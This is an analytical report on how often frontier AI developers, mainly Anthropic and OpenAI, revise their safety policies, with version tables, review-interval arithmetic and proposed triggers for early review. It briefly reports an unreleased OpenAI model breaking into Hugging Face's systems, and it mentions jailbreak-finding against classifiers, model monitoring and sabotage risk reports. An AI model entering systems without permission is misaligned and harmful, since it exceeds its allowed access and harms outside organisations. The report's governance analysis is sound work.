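# How often frontier AI developers should revise their safety policies, and the role of government standards

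## What a frontier safety policy is and who can change it

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds one. Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Lawmakers tend to use the term "framework".

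Most of these policies cover only a few kinds of harm, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly automate AI research. In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum describes the scale of these harms as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The Forum is an association of large developers, so this is the industry's own account. Companies began writing these policies without being legally required to, and they still hold most of the power to change them.

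### One threshold, from the test to the decision

Nearly every policy covers biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that an AI model that helps a laboratory find new medicines may also make it easier to create known or even novel biological threats. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addresses this risk in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

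The policy sets two capability thresholds for such weapons. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

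Developers set these thresholds in advance because decisions about safety measures may otherwise become more ad hoc, as the Frontier Model Forum argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to judge the model safe enough, and a threshold set earlier at least makes it harder to skew that judgment without anyone noticing.

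Finding out whether a model has reached the threshold is the difficult part. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers in this comparison have money, up to a year of time and no specialist training. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the description in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

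Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so developers test parts of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. METR reports that Anthropic also examined how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Someone then has to judge whether the results amount to "significant" help.

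Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's equivalent threshold measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. If a rival's model already gives novices most of the help they need, a new model with the same ability would cross the threshold under a 2021 baseline but not under one that includes the rival's model, because it adds almost nothing to what is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as unsettled. A fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, whereas a moving one allows "risk creep", in which each model adds a little to a rising level of danger.

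Anthropic's current policy no longer prescribes a particular test. It says the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use. Instead, the company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence and reasoning about each threat. This is a defensible response to immature science, but it means that Anthropic can change how it measures a threshold without revising the policy.

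For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. Separate AI models called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, though vetted users can get exemptions. Hired testers and outsiders seeking bounties look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

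Safeguards need their own tests. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic both set the goal of matching the bounty hunters and declared it met, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

For the higher threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding and would probably mean security at the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, tied safeguards more tightly to thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a defined set of Required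 Safeguards, and if Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Readers of the current version have to check whether each sentence describes Anthropic's own plan or its recommendations for the industry.

Internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger.

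The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody else has a veto. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the higher weapons threshold without needing a regulator's consent. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its list of versions that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The company must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and record what changed. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

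### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The UK government, which was preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for that November, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. It also gave them a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, with nine recommended processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", included thorough risk assessments and risk thresholds specified in advance. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework before the end of the year.

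The request became a joint promise in May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one update, on 7 February 2025, when the government added organisations to the list. MLex (2025) reported that these were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

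Under the commitments, companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, and explain how they chose those thresholds. They must also describe what they will do when a model reaches one. They promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

The text covers updating only briefly. It allows that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and in that case they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Companies must also publicly explain how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. They must also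 explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it.

The commitments contain no review interval, no rule on who must approve a change and no penalty. They call for continuous review of internal governance, but a company could lower a threshold, publish its reasons the same day and still satisfy the clause on updating.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies that METR considered comparable. METR proposed such policies in 2023, so it is hardly neutral, but its list of nine common elements is a useful summary of what a policy usually contains.

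| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will withhold a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
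| Full elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies reserved a way to revise their policies, while four had no conditions for halting development. These counts show only whether a policy includes an element, not how strong it is. For example, Cohere's framework deals more with insecure code and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe. For Anthropic, the count uses version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

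### Policy, standard, law and test

A company's policy is easy to confuse with three other things that affect it. In practice, the four differ in who can change them and what happens when a developer ignores them.

A frontier safety policy belongs to the company. A standard is a written specification of good practice agreed on by many parties, usually through a standards body, and no single developer can amend it. One example is ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, with which Anthropic planned in 2024 to align part of its security oversight. A company can choose to adopt such a standard, but it has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. Few such standards covered the severe risks of frontier AI when the first policies appeared. At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 countries committed to developing shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological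 and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and only a legislature can change the law. Laws and policies are easily confused because some laws now require a policy. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the developer still defines the thresholds in it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses separate compliance frameworks to meet legal duties that differ from it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls somewhere between a standard and a law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Among other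 things, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

In a government test, officials examine a particular model and report what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. The result may give a developer good reason to act, but it doesn't amend the developer's safety policy or, by itself, prevent a release. Testers may also depend on the developer for access. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, argued for keeping testing separate from regulation because regulatory powers would threaten the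 UK institute's standing as a trusted technical body.

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in this field:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, sits within NIST and tests AI models, largely by agreement with developers.
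- The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that tests advanced models and their safeguards.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and is the only one of the four with regulatory powers over developers.

### Three questions

Anthropic brought five versions of its safety policy into force between February and July 2026. That pace could mean the company was learning quickly or that the policy was too loose to hold anyone to, and we can't tell which from the number of versions alone.

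A company's safety promises may not be enough if the company can rewrite them. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Anthropic, itself a developer, writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

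If companies' promises are not enough, government could write the standards, test the models, check whether companies follow their policies, or order changes to those policies. These tasks require different skills and legal powers, so a body suited to one may be poorly suited to another.

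## How often developers have revised their policies since 2023

Nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and its second in April 2025, and it was still using the second in September 2026. The two companies differ much less in diligence or steadiness than these counts alone would indicate, because the counts don't reflect what the revisions did.

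The dates below come from Anthropic's changelog and the title pages of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table omits Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety policies and may have revised them. The last column is a judgement about what each version mainly did, since neither company sorts its changes this way.

| Company | Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main kind of change |
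|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First policy |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Restructuring |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Tightening and clarification |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Loosening |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Restructuring |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clarification |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Tightening |
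| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Unclear from the stated reasons |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – | First policy |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Restructuring |

Version 3.4 seems to have lasted at least into mid-November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, Zinner (2026) still linked to it as Anthropic's policy and found no entry on the company's policy page later than the August risk report.

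### Two averages for the same record

The eight gaps between Anthropic's nine versions total 1,023 days. The mean gap is 128 days, or a little over four months, and the median is 43.5 days, or about six weeks.

The mean and median differ because the gaps are uneven. Three gaps of 167, 286 and 392 days make up 83% of the whole period, and the other five average 36 days. The long gaps raise the mean, but their exact lengths don't affect the median, which would be the same if Anthropic had waited 1,000 days before its first revision instead of 392. No gap was close to the mean of 128 days, since none fell between 44 and 167.

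The gap after version 3.4 had reached 127 days by the date of Zinner's article. Including this unfinished gap leaves the mean at 128 days and moves the median only to 44. But it was already longer than any of the previous four gaps, so the rapid revisions of early 2026 had at least paused.

Neither average tells someone relying on the policy how old its text was on an ordinary day. We can work that out too. During a gap of *g* days the text ages from zero to *g*, so its average age is *g*/2, and this holds for *g* days. Long gaps therefore count twice over, once because the text gets older and once because they cover more of the calendar:

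average age = (sum of the squared gaps) ÷ (2 × sum of the gaps)

This gives about 132 days (269,961 ÷ 2,046) for Anthropic over the period from its first version to version 3.4, and about 247 days for OpenAI from December 2023 to 1 September 2026. OpenAI's text was therefore typically a little less than twice as old as Anthropic's. Comparing OpenAI's one completed gap of 484 days with Anthropic's median gap would have made the difference look elevenfold.

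The contrast shrinks further if we count only Anthropic's rewrites. Anthropic took 392 days to go from version 1.0 to 2.0 and 497 days to go from 2.0 to 3.0. OpenAI's 484 days fall between the two. The companies replaced their policies at about the same pace, but Anthropic amended its policy more often between replacements.

Those amendments also cluster after rewrites. Four came within 134 days of version 3.0, and at least one of these fixed wording in the new text that readers had found ambiguous.

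### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI kept its trial framework of December 2023 for sixteen months. It announced the replacement in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing those risks, and clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and discloses the results.

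The second version lasted longer than the first. It was 490 days old on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Before the disclosure, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had found that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the break-in.

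The rewrite was not ready when OpenAI had to decide about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI made that judgement under the second version of its framework, which was then 504 days old, and linked to the April 2025 announcement of that version.

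An old policy can still impose new requirements. OpenAI had never put a model at the Critical level before, and the designation called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's decision to start a rewrite is better evidence that the framework needed revising than its age, which doesn't show that its thresholds had failed.

### Four kinds of revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described a dangerous acceleration as one that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. It also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

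A revision tightens a policy when it adds a duty or gives someone more power to hold the company to one. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. It also let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, which Anthropic could previously have made without its consent.

Loosening a policy means removing a duty or making it lighter. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Version 2.0 extended this to six months, because the shorter schedule had led the company's teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. That reason is sensible, and the change may have produced better tests, but it still loosened the policy by allowing more time between assessments.

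A restructuring changes the parts of the policy, so the old duties no longer correspond to the new ones. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with the industry recommendations and the risk reports, and added a public roadmap of the company's safety goals. It also dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite made a similar mix of changes, including no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

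These labels fit single changes better than whole versions. Version 3.4 contains five changes, and they don't all point the same way:

- Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which the next part of this section follows through several versions.
- The full text of each risk report, with nothing blacked out, now has to reach at least 200 employees. Before, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get it. Anthropic gave the sensitivity of some information and its own growth as reasons. This is a loosening, because fewer people may be in a position to object.
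- A risk report can now describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. This makes reports easier to finish, at the cost of leaving out the latest events.
- Anthropic must disclose where it has blacked out part of a public risk report. That is a tightening, although the company noted that its previous report had already met the requirement.
- Several outside reviewers can divide a report among themselves, provided that at least one of them sees each part in full. Anthropic presented this as a clarification.

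A revision described as minor can still drop a commitment. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so preparing for them level by level would add needless complexity. On its updates page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor clarifying updates and mentioned only the new promise. Readers had to open the policy's changelog to learn that the company had dropped the old one.

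The table leaves version 3.3 unsorted because the published reasons are not enough to classify it. Anthropic revised the higher weapons threshold and "refined" the rules on when it must publish a separate analysis of a single model. Either change could have brought more models under the policy or fewer. The company published a marked-up comparison with version 3.2, which anyone assessing the revision would need to consult.

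### The AI research threshold from 2024 to 2026

Five of Anthropic's eight revisions have added or changed its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI development. Such systems could bring on all the other dangers in the policy faster than the company can prepare for them. Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, restated it in 3.0, and reworded it in 3.1 and 3.4.

Under the current wording, a developer can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with signs of further acceleration.

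Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one (9 × 2).

The July revision, version 3.4, dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but progress would otherwise be slowing down, for example because computing power has become harder to add. The two effects could cancel out, so that progress is far faster than it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, since the trend might simply continue at the same speed. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

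This revision is hard to classify. Anthropic meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace doesn't fit that description. But the revision ruled out one way of reaching the threshold as the company was getting close to it. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that conclusion. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, a small change in the definition can determine whether the company has crossed it.

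On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy permits this because it covers a doubling that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]". Meeting the threshold may be the most consequential event under the policy so far, and it did not require a new version.

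### Changes that leave the version number alone

Much of what Anthropic promises to do is now outside the numbered policy. The safety goals in its roadmap have their own record of changes. In April 2026 the company marked two goals as complete. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. On 19 October Anthropic removed another completed goal, on finding jailbreaks, more than two months before its target date. These goals describe planned safeguards, so changing one could matter more in practice than some amendments to the policy. The company calls them public goals, not hard commitments.

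Anthropic also expanded its procedure for employees to report breaches of the policy. It released the new procedure internally in February 2026 and publicly in March. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. Amodei listed this work among the company's voluntary commitments and wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise its recent voluntary actions over time.

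OpenAI changed its practices a great deal in August 2026 without revising its framework. It paused some of its training and cut certain workloads off from outside networks. It also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Looking only for new versions of the framework would miss these changes, as well as the separate compliance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May.

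A policy can also stay the same for too long when the company knows that parts of it don't work. Anthropic's first version included a commitment to update the policy regularly, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, and then stood for more than a year. When Anthropic finally replaced it, the company listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules:

- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
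- It had swapped the specified tests of autonomy for others that it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to revise the text first.
- Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show that the model was still a safe distance from the danger level. The policy had called for a sixfold margin.

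Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It addressed three of the four at least partly by changing the policy: it lengthened an interval, clarified wording and loosened its treatment of the margin. For the other, it began tracking gaps in its tests. The list is a better guide than the version number to how well Anthropic had kept up its policy, because it shows where the company's conduct had departed from its rules.

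A version history also can't show reviews that ended without a change, so a company that checked its policy every quarter and found it adequate would have the same record as one that never checked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more useful than a version history. Its section on how the policy changed since the previous report is arranged by subject, with separate entries for the two revised thresholds, the dates that reports cover, redactions and governance.

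## Choosing a review interval and the events that should force an early review

A company that promises to review its safety policy twice a year might mean that it will test its models, report on their risks, check whether the policy is still adequate, or change the text. Each can have its own schedule. A test measures what a model can do. For a risk report, the company weighs the test results against its safeguards and judges whether the remaining danger is acceptable. In a review, it decides whether the policy's thresholds and safeguards are still adequate, and it revises the text only if they aren't.

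Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the four very differently.

| Activity | Schedule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Testing models | No fixed interval, but each risk report must include test results for the models it covers |
| Reporting risk | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of single models in between |
| Reviewing the policy | An outside check of compliance about once a year, and no date for checking whether the policy is adequate |
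| Revising the policy | "As needed" |

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has analysed before. Because the 30 days start at that determination, not when staff start using the model, a slow determination also delays the analysis.

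Anthropic could pass its yearly compliance check every year even if a threshold in its policy had stopped measuring anything useful, so the check is not a policy review. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, but that promise is not among the governance commitments in version 3.4. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, but it did so by choice, and the policy would have allowed it to leave the thresholds alone.

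### Deadlines for safeguards

Version 3.0 added another timetable, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving Anthropic's security, its safeguards against misuse, its policy work and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version. Anthropic can change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. It must discuss changes and missed goals in its next risk report.

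In February 2026 Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the participants in its bug bounties. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, according to its archive of former goals. On 19 October it announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, 87 days early. Better internal jailbreak-finding is also one of the steps that the policy plans for the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic declared met on 10 November. By its own account, the company therefore had this capability 35 days before it announced that it had reached the threshold. The goal and the planned step don't match exactly, because the goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

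Review dates alone would not have achieved this, because they only determine when a company looks at its policy. The Roadmap sets a date by which the company's staff should have a safeguard in place.

### How much can change between reviews

A common measure of an AI model's ability is the length of task it can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) over an interval of *T* months. The table shows this growth for doubling times of four and seven months.

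| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

Suppose that models can do eight-hour tasks on the day of a review, and that the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months. If a company waits a year for its next review, its models will be able to do 64-hour tasks by then, or eight working days of work. With quarterly reviews, they would be able to do tasks of about 13 hours by the next one.

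Doubling times can also change between reviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to the company's internal data studied how fast its models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index doesn't measure task length, but if growth in task length sped up in the same proportion, a seven-month doubling time would shorten to 3.7 months (7 ÷ 1.9), close to the faster case in the table. Across the confidence interval, the doubling time would be 2.5 to 4.7 months, and task length would grow 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold between half-yearly reviews.

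A company can also decide how much growth in ability it will accept between reviews and use the formula to work out the interval. If it wants ability to no more than double, the interval can be no longer than the doubling time. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the company would have to cut a six-month interval to a little over three months to keep growth between reviews the same.

Evidence may already be weeks old when a company reviews its policy, which adds to the effective interval. METR worked with Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A test result from the start of such a study is 11 weeks old by the end. If a company used evidence of that age and reviewed its policy every three months, the evidence would be about five and a half months old by the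 next review. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow 2.6-fold in that time, rather than the 1.7-fold in the table. A company that wants shorter gaps may therefore gain as much by producing evidence faster as by reviewing its policy more often.

None of these factors measures risk. A model that can do longer tasks in accounting may be no better at making a pathogen, and an attempt to build a weapon may depend on one difficult step that takes a specialist an hour. Risk also depends on who can use the model and whether the safeguards hold. It may barely change while ability doubles, then rise sharply when a model gets past the last obstacle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, even though it says the company might already have crossed its early-warning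 threshold. The arithmetic still shows how quickly test results and assumptions go out of date.

### The case for longer intervals

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in version 2.0 of its safety policy, after one round of tests finished three days late. Its teams had used the delay to get better at drawing out the model's full ability, and Anthropic judged that this had improved the tests.

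Missing the deadline by three days hardly mattered, because task length grows by only about 1% in that time if it doubles every seven months. Extending the interval from three months to six is a much larger concession, since it raises the growth between tests from 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The missed deadline is therefore a poor reason for the longer interval, which has to be justified by the quality of the tests.

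That argument is fairly strong. A hurried test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a late one that finds it, because the company then proceeds with false assurance. Outside reviewers also need time. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and METR's larger study took most of a quarter. If a company demanded such a study every three months, its staff would be answering questions almost continuously.

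Frequent changes to a safety policy also have drawbacks. Employees have to learn the new rules, and outsiders have to work out what has changed. Each revision gives the developer another chance to drop a duty that has become inconvenient.

These arguments support testing carefully and revising sparingly, but they don't justify long gaps between policy reviews, because a review can use tests the company has already run and can end without any change. A short quarterly meeting to check whether the latest results have made a threshold obsolete takes little effort compared with producing those results.

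Version 2.0 also had a limit that adjusted to the speed of progress. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, even if six months had not passed. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months and the six-month limit would come first. If the rate of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, the fourfold limit would come first, after about 3.8 months. Version 3.4 has neither limit on testing, although the three-to-six-month interval for risk reports serves some of the same purpose.

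### Events that should start a review

The policy should name in advance the events that require an early review, in terms specific enough that two people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether one had happened. "A significant change in the risk landscape" is too vague, because the company can always decide that the change wasn't significant. The policy should also say who declares that an event has happened and set a deadline for completing the review.

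The obvious trigger for an early review is a model crossing a capability threshold, but this may come too late or lead to long arguments about whether the model has crossed. Anthropic faced this difficulty in February 2026, when its policy still required a special analysis of misalignment risk for any model that crossed one of its automated-research thresholds. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than that one, so it published a report for Opus 4.6 without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. Comparing a new model with a named older one is much easier than deciding whether it could do a researcher's job,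 and a company can use the comparison to trigger an early review.

The choice of measure greatly affects when an early review is triggered. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's central estimate was that the overall pace of progress had increased by a factor of 1.9. A trigger based on staff reporting doubled productivity would therefore have gone off long before one based on progress doubling. The company could defend either trigger if it chose before seeing the results.

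A failed safeguard is a separate trigger, because it can make a model more dangerous even if the model's abilities haven't changed. The policy could define failure as a jailbreak that reliably gets past the weapons classifiers, the theft of model weights, or a period in which required monitoring was not running. Anthropic must already account for noteworthy departures from its described safeguards in its next risk report, but that could be almost six months away. The company could fix a jailbreak in a day and still need to review its policy, if the jailbreak worked because the policy's standard for testing classifiers was too low.

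Serious incidents are often easier to check from outside, since the victim may know what happened. A model that enters another organisation's systems without permission should trigger an early review, even if it does no lasting damage. Near misses should too. If a company waits for proven harm, it ignores evidence that could show where its policy is weak before serious harm occurs.

A new law is the simplest trigger for an early review because its effective date is public. The review should finish before that date, and if the law limits the time between reviews, the company's schedule must stay within that limit. Anthropic handles legal duties that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so a new law might not change the policy. Someone still needs to compare the documents to make sure employees aren't using conflicting definitions of the same risk.

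### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of an incident trigger, because a model breaking into another company's systems would meet almost any definition of a serious incident. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions and monitoring in August, but its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework took longer. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version in September when it made one of the most important decisions the framework covers, judging that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

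OpenAI was right to take emergency measures before rewriting its framework. Cutting off a network connection may reduce danger the same day, while a new threshold written in a hurry may be worse than the old one. In the meantime, though, OpenAI still had to decide what to do about its most capable model using a framework it had acknowledged needed replacing. A policy can deal with this by setting separate deadlines for emergency measures and for new text. It can also require the company to state publicly which parts of the old text it no longer considers adequate, and what rules apply to releases until it has replaced them.

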